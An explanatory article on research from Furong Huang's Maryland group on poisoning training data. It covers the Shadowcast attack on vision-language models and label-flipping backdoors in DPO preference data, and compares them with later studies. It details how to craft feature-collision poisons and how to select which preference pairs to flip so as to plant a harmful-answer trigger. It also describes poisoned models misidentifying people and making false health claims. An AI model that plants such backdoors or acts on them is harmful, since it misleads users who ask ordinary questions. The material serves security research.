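# Furong Huang's work on data poisoning of vision-language models and preference training

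## Data poisoning, instruction tuning and preference training

Data poisoning means changing or adding training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, only a way to get examples into its training data. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date the first known case to 2006, when the target was a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Later targets included spam filters and image classifiers, where a successful attack usually caused the model to assign a wrong category. An attacker can alter the output in more ways when a model answers in free text.

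Furong Huang's group at the University of Maryland produced two studies of data poisoning. In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) poisoned the data developers use to fine-tune vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) poisoned preference data, the records of which of two responses a person liked better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on those records.

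Huang is an associate professor of computer science, and her University of Maryland page lists trustworthy machine learning, sequential decision-making and generative AI among her main areas. Her students and collaborators come first in the author lists. Yuancheng Xu, first author of Shadowcast, posted it online on 5 February 2024, and the machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted it for that year. Pankayaraj Pathmanathan, first author of the preference study, posted it on 17 June 2024. The published version, which replaced "LLM alignment" in the title with "DPO", appeared in April 2025 in the proceedings of AAAI, another large AI conference.

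### Poisoning, jailbreaks and backdoors

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to bypass the restrictions on a model's output. Vassilev and colleagues class it among attacks by the system's primary user, so the harmful answer goes to the person who wanted it. Poisoning happens during training, and its victims can be people who ask innocent questions. Xu and colleagues base much of their argument on this contrast. Their attack targets anyone who shows the model an ordinary photo of a subject the attacker has chosen.

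A backdoor is a behaviour planted in training that appears only when the input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger. If the trigger is a secret word, ordinary users will almost never set it off, and the backdoor amounts to a jailbreak that the attacker installed in advance. Other poisoning attacks, including Shadowcast, need no trigger and change how the model responds to a whole class of everyday inputs. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried attacks both with and without a trigger.

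Poisoned data also differs in how it looks to a reviewer. A careful reviewer will throw out a photo of a dog labelled "fish". In clean-label poisoning, every example looks correctly labelled, which for a VLM means that the text fits the picture. In preference data, the label records which response the annotator chose, and a label flip marks the other response as chosen instead. A flipped pair is mislabelled by definition, but it doesn't look odd at a glance. To catch it, a reviewer has to read both responses and disagree with the recorded choice.

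Researchers usually report the poison rate, the number of poisoned examples as a share of the training data. The rate means little without the size of the dataset, which varies enormously between training stages. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, list pre-training, fine-tuning and preference alignment as separate stages an attacker can target. The Maryland group targeted fine-tuning and preference alignment, where the datasets are much smaller than in pre-training.

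### Visual instruction tuning

Visual instruction tuning means fine-tuning a pretrained VLM on images paired with instructions and good answers. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method with a model called LLaVA. LLaVA's successor, LLaVA-1.5, was the main target in Shadowcast.

LLaVA has a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The vision encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called features. Liu and colleagues took this encoder from CLIP, an existing model that relates images to text. The connector converts the features into vectors like those the language model uses to represent words. In the original LLaVA, the connector is a single matrix W, so the language model receives W·Z, where Z is the list of features. The language model uses these vectors and the user's question to generate an answer, one piece of text at a time.

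Liu and colleagues trained the system in two stages. They first froze the vision encoder and the language model, leaving their weights unchanged, and trained only the connector on 595,000 captioned images. Then they trained the connector and the language model together on 158,000 instruction examples, with the vision encoder still frozen. Both stages adjusted the unfrozen weights to make the target answer more probable, given the image and the instruction.

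Many later projects reduce training compute further with LoRA, which leaves the language model's original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices instead. Xu and colleagues used it, following the official LLaVA-1.5 settings. *OnceSelect* (2026), a study of how to choose instruction data, still fine-tunes LLaVA with a frozen vision encoder, a trainable two-layer connector and LoRA.

The frozen encoder helps an attacker. An image has the same features before and after fine-tuning, so anyone with a copy of the encoder can work out in advance what the rest of the model will receive. The rest of the model receives no other information about the image, so the language model can't distinguish two images with the same features, however different they look to a person.

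Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, had already exploited this in image classifiers. (This is W. Ronny Huang, not Furong Huang, but Tom Goldstein of Maryland is an author of both this paper and Shadowcast.) Their technique, feature collision, alters an image slightly so that its features match those of a different image. To make a classifier call one particular photo of a fish a dog, the attacker starts from a photo of a dog and looks for a new image whose features are close to the fish's and whose pixels are close to the original dog photo's. The result still looks like the dog, so a human labeller will correctly call it one. Training on it then shifts the classifier's boundary so that those features count as "dog". The untouched fish photo has nearly the same features, so the classifier usually calls it a dog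 too.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a pretrained network in which they retrained only the last layer. They added one poison image to the training set and repeated the experiment 1,099 times, each time with a different target photo. The attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the poisoned model gives the response the attacker wanted, was 100%. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%, which a developer would hardly have noticed. The success rate was so high partly because the last layer had 2,048 trainable weights and the training set only 1,801 images, so the classifier was certain to fit every example, including the poison. The researchers warn against expecting 100% in other settings.

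The attack was much harder when all the layers were trainable, and it then took about 50 poison images to reach success rates of up to 60%. Shafahi and colleagues examined one such case and found that the early layers had changed during retraining and moved the poison image back among the others of its own class, which undid the collision. A frozen encoder can't change in this way, so a VLM that uses one lacks this protection. But a VLM also differs from a dog-or-fish classifier, because it has a language model on top of the features and outputs paragraphs, and in early 2024 it was an open question how well the attack would carry over.

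### Preference training: PPO and DPO

Instruction tuning trains a model to copy good answers, while preference training uses comparisons between answers. Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt x and two responses, one marked as chosen (y_w, for "win") and one as rejected (y_l, for "lose"). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the general name for training a model towards responses that people prefer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the older method of doing this before introducing a replacement.

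It begins with an assumption about people. Suppose that every response has a hidden score r\*(x, y), its reward. Call the scores of two responses to the same prompt r₁ and r₂. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, turns them into choices:

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers the first response to the second. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the first response has a 50% chance of being preferred. If its score is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%.

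Nobody can observe r\*, so developers train a separate network to estimate it. This is the reward model r_φ, where φ stands for its weights. Write s_w for the score it gives the chosen response, r_φ(x, y_w), and s_l for the score it gives the rejected one, r_φ(x, y_l). Training minimises the average of this loss over all preference pairs:

$$-\log\sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

The loss is small when the reward model scores the chosen response (y_w) well above the rejected one (y_l). A label flip swaps y_w and y_l, so minimizing the same loss trains the model to score the originally rejected response higher.

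Next comes the language model itself, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. The aim is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the language model, with weights θ, gives response y to prompt x. E stands for an average and D for the preference dataset, so the first term is the average reward of the responses that the model generates to the dataset's prompts during training. The second is a penalty for leaving the reference model π_ref, the model as it stood before this stage. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two sets of probabilities have drifted apart, and β sets the price of drifting. Without the penalty, training could push the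 model towards strange text on which the reward model's scores are no longer accurate.

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to drop the reward model. The PPO objective has an exact solution for any reward r. The best model takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big)$$

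Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive even to estimate. But the equation also works backwards. Solved for the reward, it gives r(x,y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Since Z(x) depends only on the prompt, it is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is the DPO loss. It has the same form as the reward model's loss, again averaged over all preference pairs, but a new quantity r̂ replaces the reward model's scores:

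$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big), \qquad \text{where } \hat r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The implicit reward, r̂(y), is positive if training has made a response more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if less probable. With β = 0.1, a response whose probability has doubled has an implicit reward of about 0.07. The Maryland group ranked pairs for poisoning by the gap in implicit reward between the chosen and the rejected response, which they called the DPO score.

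Under PPO, a flipped label can affect the language model only through the reward model, which scores text that the language model has generated, whereas under DPO the label is part of the language model's own loss. Each DPO update raises the probability of y_w, the response labelled as preferred, and lowers that of y_l, the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues show that the update is strongest when the model's current ranking of the pair disagrees with the label. A model that has learned the honest preference will disagree with a flipped label, so the better it has learned that preference, the more strongly the flipped pair trains it in the opposite direction.

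### Poisoned feedback before DPO

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, had measured the effect of poisoned data on PPO training. In their attack, an annotator writes harmful prompts ending in the word "SUDO" and marks the more harmful of two responses as better. The goal is a universal backdoor, a trigger that unlocks harmful answers on any topic. They simulated the attack by altering part of a public dataset of roughly 42,500 comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, and they report poison rates as shares of that dataset.

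On test prompts with the trigger, a clean reward model with 7 billion parameters scored the safer response higher in 73% of pairs. That fell to 42.5% when 0.5% of the data (212 conversations) was poisoned, and to about 30% when 4% was poisoned. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger did not drop, so ordinary testing would have missed the poisoning.

The language model was much harder to poison. Rando and Tramèr compared its answers to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, and the universal backdoor emerged only at a poison rate of 5%, for both the 7 and 13 billion parameter models. A rate of 3% was enough if PPO ran for two passes over the data instead of one, though the backdoor was then weaker. It was also enough if all the poison dealt with a single topic, such as murder, but then the effect spread little to other topics. Pathmanathan and colleagues cite the requirement for PPO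 as "at least 4%", slightly below Rando and Tramèr's own threshold. None of the sample answers that Rando and Tramèr print from models poisoned at 4% complies with a harmful request.

Part of the explanation is that a malicious annotator can mislabel the responses that train the reward model, but cannot choose or label what the language model generates during PPO. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF tolerates bad labels in general, because honest annotators disagree so often. Poisoning the most harmful conversations, instead of random ones, made little difference to the reward model.

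Rando and Tramèr's result depends on assumptions that favor the attacker, including that nobody checks the labels and that the developer reuses the attacker's prompts in the PPO stage. Even so, 5% of this dataset is more than 2,000 conversations, which they thought might be impractical for a real attacker to poison. Their experiments covered PPO and plain supervised fine-tuning, but not DPO.

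## Shadowcast: poisoning a vision-language model with matching images and captions

Shadowcast applied feature collision to vision-language models that generate text. Earlier poisoning attacks on image-and-text models had used mismatched images and captions. A reviewer has a fair chance of noticing a mismatch in fine-tuning data, which developers curate more carefully than pre-training data. Xu and colleagues therefore used only clean-label poisoning, in which each poisoned image appears to match its caption.

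### What the attacker can do

The attacker can add image-and-text pairs to the data a developer uses for visual instruction tuning, and can collect ordinary photos of two concepts, the original concept and the destination concept. The attacker wants the model to describe the destination concept when it is shown a photo of the original concept. The attacker cannot control the training process, the finished model or the photos that users later show it.

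Xu and colleagues considered two levels of attacker knowledge. In the grey-box setting, the attacker needs only a copy of the model's vision encoder. This is realistic for open models, many of which use public encoders. In the black-box setting, the attacker has no access to the target model and has to make the poison with a different open VLM.

A Label Attack tries to make the model mistake one thing for another. The two label tasks are to make it identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden and a car's check-engine light as a low-fuel light. A Persuasion Attack tries to make the model describe a concept falsely, such as by calling junk food (represented by photos of hamburgers and fries) healthy or saying that children's video games are good for physical health.

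### How a true caption teaches a false answer

Take a photo of Biden, x_d, and a photo of Trump, x_o. The attacker looks for a third image, x_p, that solves

$$\min_{x_p}\; \lVert F(x_p) - F(x_o)\rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x_p - x_d\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

F is the vision encoder, and F(x) is the list of features it computes for an image x. The attack minimises the distance between the features of the new image, x_p, and those of the Trump photo. The constraint limits how much any single colour value in the Biden photo can change. Xu and colleagues set ε to 8/255, so a colour value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 can move by at most 8, and x_p still looks like the Biden photo.

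The attacker pairs x_p with a caption t_d about Joe Biden giving a speech. A reviewer sees Biden, reads "Biden" and has no reason to object. During fine-tuning, the frozen encoder passes F(x_p) to the rest of the model, and training reduces the loss

$$-\log p_\theta\big(t_d \mid F(x_p),\, q\big)$$

where q is the instruction and θ stands for the weights that training can change. Since F(x_p) is close to F(x_o), every step that makes the Biden caption more probable for the poison image also makes it more probable for the Trump photo. Later, a user uploads a new, untouched photo of Trump and asks who it is. Its features resemble those of other Trump photos, and the model answers "Joe Biden".

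That last step makes the attack harder than the original feature collision. Shafahi and colleagues aimed each attack at one photo they already had, but Shadowcast has to work on photos the attacker has never seen. Xu and colleagues paired the Biden and Trump photos at random, so a set of poisons imitates many different Trump photos and covers more of the range where a new one is likely to fall.

An ordinary caption for a nutritious meal may list the ingredients without mentioning health, so training on it would teach the model little about healthiness. Xu and colleagues therefore had one model describe each picture and another rewrite the description to emphasize the destination concept. For a photo of children playing soccer, the final caption praises soccer as exercise. That praise fits the photo and becomes false only when the model associates it with the features of children playing video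 games.

### Success rates on LLaVA-1.5

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 clean image-caption pairs plus 5 to 200 poisoned ones. They report the poison rate as a share of the clean pairs, so 50 poisoned pairs is a rate of 1.4%. For each original concept, they tested the model on 200 photos that they had not used to make the poison. They counted a Label Attack as successful only if the model's answer mentioned the destination concept but not the original one.

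With 30 poisons, just under 1% of the clean pairs, the success rate was above 60%. With more than 50, it was over 95% for Trump-to-Biden and over 80% for the warning lights. Three differently worded questions per task gave similar results. The attack also worked on a second model, MiniGPT-v2, where about 50 poisons were enough for success rates above 50%. A poison image took an average of 86 seconds to make on one workstation graphics card, so an attacker could make 50 in about 72 minutes.

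The poisoned models scored almost the same as the clean one on two standard benchmarks, VizWiz (questions blind people asked about their own photos) and GQA (questions about everyday scenes). This is unsurprising because the attack changes answers about one narrow subject, and general benchmarks presumably contain few questions about it.

Persuasion Attacks are harder to score, because a model can describe food as healthy in many ways. Xu and colleagues gave each question and answer to GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, and asked whether the answer matched the attacker's claim. Human raters agreed with its judgments 99% of the time across 270 answers for each persuasion task.

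In the video-game task, LLaVA-1.5 already described video games as good for physical health on about half of the test images after training on clean data alone. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that Shadowcast can also shift a model that starts out neutral. But with that baseline, a poisoned model that reached a 90% success rate would have gained only about 40 percentage points from the poison. The junk-food task is better evidence, at least in the examples they print, where the clean model correctly calls the burgers unhealthy.

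### Other models, cropping and compression

In the black-box tests, where the attacker lacks the target model's vision encoder, Xu and colleagues made poison images with InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-v2 and used them to poison LLaVA-1.5. These models have different encoders, so images that collide in one may not collide in another. The attack was weaker overall but usually still worked. Adding more poison raised the success rate in every case except the junk-food task with images made on MiniGPT-v2.

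Developers also process training images in ways that could weaken a small perturbation. The attack remained effective on all four tasks when images were randomly resized and cropped during training, and it worked better if the attacker had accounted for the cropping when making the poisoned images. Compressing every training image as a JPEG beforehand weakened the attack more, leaving it effective on only three of the four tasks. Accounting for compression when making the poisoned images improved the success rate in most cases.

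Xu and colleagues tested cropping and compression, which are routine steps, but no defence designed to stop poisoning, and they name this as a limitation. They mention filtering and adversarial training, which have helped image classifiers, but warn that both may take a lot of computation for VLMs or make them less accurate.

### Did anyone try to spot the poison?

Xu and colleagues describe the poison as undetectable by human inspection, but their human study didn't test this. Eleven participants rated answers from clean and poisoned models on whether they matched the attacker's claim, how coherent they were and how well they fitted the image. Nobody had to pick out poisoned training images from a mix of clean and poisoned ones. The only evidence for stealth is the limit on pixel changes and some printed examples.

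*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) later applied feature collision, with the same limit of 8/255, to the training of reward models for image generators. It included a blind test, of a kind Shadowcast lacked, with 120 image pairs per condition and three annotators per pair. People flagged only 0.83% of the altered images as anomalous. The images were AI-generated, so the result may not carry over exactly to photographs of politicians.

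*CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a study of a rival attack, shows Shadowcast images with visible noise in the background. The study sets the "perturbation rate" of the older methods to 0.1. If that figure is the pixel limit on a scale from 0 to 1, it is about three times Shadowcast's original limit of 0.031, so more noise would be expected. Guo and colleagues also call Shadowcast a dirty-label attack, because the attacker writes new captions and can't poison an existing pair by changing the image alone. The disagreement is about terminology, since the captions still match the images and a reviewer who compares them will find nothing wrong.

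The study also doesn't show that poisoned answers mislead people, because it didn't measure whether the answers changed readers' minds. Raters were told to ignore whether an answer was factually right about the target concept. For example, an answer that called junk food healthy because it contained cucumber was to get a high relevance score if the picture showed cucumber. Under these rules, coherence held up well, and relevance fell slightly on the junk-food task.

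The printed answers suggest that a Persuasion Attack can succeed in two ways. Asked about a hamburger and fries, one poisoned model described fresh vegetables, including broccoli, with chicken or beef. This reads more like a description of a different meal than an argument for junk food, as one would expect if the model had learned to treat burger features as healthy-food features. A person looking at the burger might well notice the mismatch. In a video-game example, the model correctly named the activity and then claimed that it improved reflexes and motor skills, which is much closer to persuasion. The automatic judge read only the text and counted both kinds of answer as successes.

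### The 0% result in BackdoorVLM

The most serious challenge to Shadowcast's numbers is *BackdoorVLM* (November 2025), a benchmark of 12 attacks in which Shadowcast had a success rate of 0.0% on both LLaVA-1.5-7B and the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The attack aimed to make the models output "banana" when shown a car. The training data contained 200 poisoned examples and about 20,000 clean ones, a ratio of roughly 1%.

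The poison rate can't explain the gap. Xu and colleagues got more than 60% success with 30 poisons, at a slightly lower rate than the benchmark, which used more than six times as many poisons. Both studies used LLaVA-1.5 and kept the vision encoder frozen.

*BackdoorVLM* explains this result by saying that Shadowcast was designed for swaps within similar categories and does not carry over to unrelated ones. All four original tasks fit that description: two politicians, two dashboard lights, two kinds of food and two children's activities. A banana photo has much less in common with a street scene, and the permitted pixel changes may not be enough to bring their features together. The benchmark does not report how close the features came, so this is only a plausible guess. It also used a shorter optimisation than the original to make the images, which could have left the features further apart.

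The clean data may matter at least as much. For swaps of this kind, *BackdoorVLM* keeps correctly labelled examples of the source concept in the training set so that the backdoor responds only to its trigger. This makes sense for attacks with a trigger, but Shadowcast has none. Its test input is an ordinary photo of a car, so these examples train the model to give the answer that the attacker wants to replace. The other clean examples come from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which cars are common. Xu and colleagues don't report how many of their 3,500 clean pairs showed Trump or a check-engine light, but there were probably few in such a small general-purpose set.

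A simplified calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the collision is perfect, so that every poison has the same features as every car photo. A model that fits its training data will then give each answer a probability equal to its share of the examples with those features. With 200 poisons and 500 correctly labelled cars, "banana" gets

$$\frac{200}{200+500} \approx 29\%$$

A model that always outputs the most probable word will answer "car" every time, so the measured success rate will be 0%. With 200 poisons and only 50 correctly labelled cars, "banana" has a probability of 80% and the measured success rate is 100%. The poison rate, as a share of 20,000 clean examples, is the same in both cases. Real features never match perfectly, and a pretrained model can already recognise cars, but the calculation shows that the same poison rate can produce complete success or complete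 failure.

Other results in the same benchmark fit this account. An attack called Blended lays a faint picture over the photo as a trigger and changes the text to match the attacker's goal. It achieved 70.2% on the car-to-banana swap with LLaVA-1.5 at about the same poison rate, so the model could learn the swap. The overlay distinguishes the poisoned examples from ordinary cars, so correct examples without it don't contradict them.

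The remaining differences look less important:

- **Questions.** The original test asked directly for a name. *BackdoorVLM* used varied questions, such as what has stopped at an intersection, where the wording itself makes "car" a likely answer and "banana" a very unlikely one.
- **Scoring.** The benchmark required the word "banana" in place of "car". This is stricter than the scoring of Persuasion Attacks, but the original Label Attacks also had to pass a word test.
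- **Fine-tuning.** The benchmark updated all the weights of the language model and connector for two passes over the data, where Xu and colleagues used LoRA for one. In a separate test with a different image trigger, *BackdoorVLM* found concept swaps somewhat easier to plant with LoRA (82.3%, against 64.8% with full fine-tuning). That is a real effect, but far too small to turn 95% into zero.

The benchmark later repeated three image-trigger attacks with about 1,000 poisons, or 5% of the clean data, and two that had been weak at 1% became much stronger. That test did not include Shadowcast, so it is unknown whether more poison would have made it work. The 0.0% is best read as a failure under conditions that were hard for this attack, not as a failed replication of the Trump and Biden result. Those conditions are plausible, though, because an attacker who wants to change what a model says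 about something common will usually face many correct examples.

### Later baselines called "Shadowcast"

A month after the benchmark, Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) reported success rates of 83% to 93% across two models and four datasets for a baseline they called "ShadowCast" in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*. These rates do not necessarily contradict the 0%, because they tested the baseline on images into which they had inserted a trigger, and counted an output as a success if it contained a preset target text. The original attack needs no change to the user's photo and plants no fixed phrase.

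Shen and colleagues also tested a version without triggers. They replaced "dog" with "cat" in the training text, then checked whether the model stopped mentioning cats in photos of cats. The ShadowCast baseline succeeded 4% to 21% of the time, depending on the dataset. On the two smaller datasets, its rate was about the same as the 4% they recorded for a clean model. These low rates are also weak evidence about Shadowcast itself, because the test swaps words in the text and measures whether a word disappears, while the original attack uses captions that fit the picture.

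Guo and colleagues tested another adaptation, meant to make a model mention dogs when a photo of people carries a trigger. With a poison rate of 5%, it succeeded 56% to 58% of the time in captioning and 63% to 66% in question answering. People and dogs are different categories, so this is some evidence that unrelated categories alone don't explain the benchmark's result of zero.

| Study | Intended change | Trigger in the test image? | Success rate |
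|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trump to Biden | No | Over 95% with more than 50 poisons |
| *BackdoorVLM* | Car to banana | No | 0.0% |
| Shen and colleagues | Insert a preset text | Yes | 83–93% |
| Shen and colleagues | Stop mentioning cats | No | 4–21% |
| Guo and colleagues | People to dogs | Yes | 56–66% |

None of these later studies repeated any of the four original tasks. The closest to a retest was *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026), which used Shadowcast's Trump and Biden photos but poisoned data for a different training stage, DPO. Feature collision had a success rate of only 12.5% in that setting.

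## Poisoning the preference data used to align language models

Four months after Shadowcast, Huang's group posted its study of poisoning preference data. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume an attacker who can flip preference labels but can't write or edit responses. The attacker wants the model to give harmful answers on any topic. In the backdoor version, the attacker also adds a trigger to the end of each poisoned prompt, so that the model gives harmful answers when the trigger appears rather than all the time.

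They used the dataset from Rando and Tramèr's PPO experiments, 42,537 pairs of responses in which annotators had marked the less harmful one. Poison rates in this study are shares of that total, so 0.5% is about 212 pairs. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, three open models with about 7 billion parameters each.

Much of the study is about which pairs to flip. The simplest method is to pick at random. To pick by DPO score, the attacker trains a copy of the model on the clean data, then flips the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. For gradient selection, the attacker also trains a copy on clean data, but flips the pairs whose individual updates point most strongly in the average direction of all updates. To cover many kinds of harm, the attacker can instead take a larger set of high-scoring pairs, group the prompts by meaning and draw evenly from each group.

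### Why the DPO score works

Write m for a pair's margin in implicit reward, r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l). In DPO, each pair contributes this to the update:

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The bracket gives the direction of the update, and the factor σ(−m) is the pair's weight.

Suppose a partly trained model has a margin of 2.0 on some pair. The weight is σ(−2) = 0.12, because the model already ranks the two responses correctly. If the attacker flips the label, the margin becomes −2.0 and the update points the other way. The weight becomes σ(2) = 0.88, about 7.4 times as large. For a pair with a margin of 0.5, flipping the label makes the weight only 1.6 times as large.

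Pathmanathan and colleagues use the term "DPO score" confusingly. In their gradient formula it refers to the weight σ(−m), but they rank pairs by the margin m itself. A pair with a high margin has a low weight until the attacker flips its preference label. They also describe the method more clearly, as picking the flips that maximise the error of a cleanly trained model.

The worked example also leaves out how the weights change during training. The developer's model starts out identical to the reference model, so every margin is 0 and every pair, including the flipped ones, has a weight of 0.5. The margin of 2.0 comes from the attacker's own clean copy. A flipped pair gains extra weight only if the developer's model learns the honest preference from other pairs.

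Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) qualify the example further in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. Flipping a pair adds a false signal and removes an honest one. In the example, the false signal has a weight of 0.88 and the honest one had a weight of 0.12, so the total change is 1. At a margin of 0, both weights are 0.5, so the total is also 1. Yang and colleagues study log-linear models, where the probability of a response depends on a weighted sum of fixed features and training changes only the weights θ. They prove that a flip in such a model shifts the gradient by the same amount throughout training, whatever the margin. This amount is βv, where v is the difference between the features of the two responses.

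If the margin doesn't change the size of the shift, why does selecting by margin help? In a log-linear model, the margin under the attacker's clean copy is

$$m = \beta v\cdot(\theta_{\text{clean}}-\theta_{\text{ref}})$$

This is the shift βv measured along the direction in which clean training moved the weights. So flipping the pairs with the highest DPO scores most directly counteracts clean training. Random flips point in many directions and partly cancel out. Real language models aren't log-linear, but this is probably a better explanation than the weights alone.

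The score may also filter out pairs in which neither response is clearly safer. Rando and Tramèr's clean reward model agreed with the label on only 73% of test pairs, which suggests that there are many such pairs. Flipping the label on one of them teaches the model little about being harmful.

### Results on three models

GPT-4 rated answers to 200 test prompts from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request). After five passes over the data, Llama 2 averaged 3.42 on prompts with the trigger when the attacker had flipped the 0.5% of pairs with the highest DPO scores. It averaged 2.26 with 0.5% of pairs poisoned at random, and 3.43 with 4% poisoned at random. By this measure, about 212 selected pairs did as much damage as 1,700 random ones. At 0.1%, or about 43 pairs, selection made no difference (2.28 against 2.30).

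An average of 3.42 is a partial compromise. On GPT-4's scale, a 3 means the answer engages with the request without precautions but isn't glaringly inappropriate, and a 4 means it includes explicitly prohibited content. Selected poison at 4% reached an average of 4.24.

The match between 3.42 and 3.43 is also imprecise. Random poison was rated lower at 5% (2.93) than at 4% (3.43), so differences of half a point may be noise.

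Pathmanathan and colleagues also scored the answers with a reward model trained on clean data. The poison score is how much worse this model rates the answer when the prompt contains the trigger. Pathmanathan and colleagues give these scores for all three models in the preprint, here after five passes:

| Poison rate | Llama 2: random / selected | Mistral: random / selected | Gemma: random / selected |
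|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.08 / 2.46 | 0.14 / 1.62 | −0.12 / 2.49 |
| 1% | 0.36 / 2.95 | 0.58 / 4.57 | 1.8 / 5.0 |
| 4% | 3.02 / 5.55 | 3.01 / 6.22 | 5.25 / 5.98 |
| 5% | 4.26 / 5.8 | 3.57 / 6.85 | 6.27 / 7.23 |

Selecting which examples to poison made the attack more effective in every comparison, often by a lot. On Llama 2, poisoning 0.5% of the data this way was nearly as effective as poisoning 4% at random. On Mistral and Gemma, it was only about half as effective as the 4% random attack, and the attacker needed to poison roughly 1% to match or approach that attack.

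Training length also mattered. After two passes over the data, poisoning a selected 0.5% of it had barely changed the rating GPT-4 gave Llama 2 (2.09, against 1.99 for random poison) and had no visible effect on Mistral. Gemma was almost as badly affected after two passes as after five. A lower β, which lets the model move further from the reference model, also strengthened the attack.

The more elaborate selection methods didn't beat choosing pairs by DPO score alone. Gradient selection did better than random selection but worse than the DPO score. On Mistral after five passes, poisoning the top 1% of the data by DPO score gave a poison score of 4.57. Using gradients to narrow a larger set of high-scoring pairs down to 1% gave 2.82, and spreading the poison across ten groups of prompts gave 4.35.

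### Without a trigger

Without a trigger, the attack needed far more poisoned data. On Mistral, flipping the 25% of pairs with the highest scores (more than 10,600 pairs) had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random. Pathmanathan and colleagues call this impractical.

The difference makes sense because, with a trigger, the model can learn to prefer safe answers in general and harmful ones when the trigger appears, so the clean pairs don't contradict the poisoned ones. Without a trigger, the clean and flipped pairs give conflicting labels for the same kinds of prompts. When 50% of the pairs are flipped at random, the model learns nothing about harm from the labels. The attacker has then cancelled the safety training, which is a weaker result than teaching the model to be harmful.

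The log-linear model suggests why poisoning a selected 25% of the pairs could match poisoning 50% at random. On the first update every pair has equal weight, so progress toward the honest preferences is proportional to the total DPO score of the honest pairs minus that of the flipped pairs. An attacker who flips pairs at random must flip half of them to bring that progress to zero. One who flips the highest-scoring pairs needs only enough to make up half of the total score, and the top quarter could plausibly do that.

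### Is DPO easier to poison than PPO?

According to the study's abstract, a backdoor needs "at least 4%" poisoned data with PPO but 0.5% with DPO. The two figures also come from different poison selection and training lengths, since Rando and Tramèr's PPO threshold was for unselected poison and one pass, while the DPO figure, on Llama 2, was for selected poison and five passes.

With random poison, DPO also needed about 4% to 5%. Pathmanathan and colleagues compared DPO and PPO with 10% random poison and found similar results. In the preprint, they acknowledge that with random poison DPO "didn't show an additional vulnerability compared to PPO". The AAAI version omits that remark, but its abstract still contrasts the two methods.

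The claim that DPO is more vulnerable than PPO to *selected* poison rests on a comparison between two studies with different selection methods. Rando and Tramèr had found that choosing the most harmful examples made little difference to the reward model. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages protect it, which is plausible, but they report no PPO run with the pairs that worked so well against DPO.

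To score the pairs for the 0.5% attack, the attacker also needs the clean dataset and a copy of the model to train on it. The attacker must then be able to flip any pair in the dataset and edit its prompt. An annotator who labels 1% of the data can choose only from that 1%, which will contain few of the top-scoring pairs. Someone who publishes or hosts the whole dataset could more plausibly carry out the attack. The 0.5% result is for a universal backdoor, which the preprint's introduction describes as less practical because annotators would have to add triggers to prompts.

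An attacker without access to the developer's model could use a different model to score the pairs. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, or about 47 pairs, compared with about one expected by chance. Llama 2 had almost no overlap with either. Pathmanathan and colleagues measured only this overlap and didn't train one model on pairs selected with another, so their results don't show how well the attack transfers. It might still work between models with low overlap, because a pair outside a model's top 0.5% can still have a high score.

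In a follow-up, Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *AdvBDGen*, installed backdoors with varied triggers by poisoning 3% of the data.

### What theory says about the comparison

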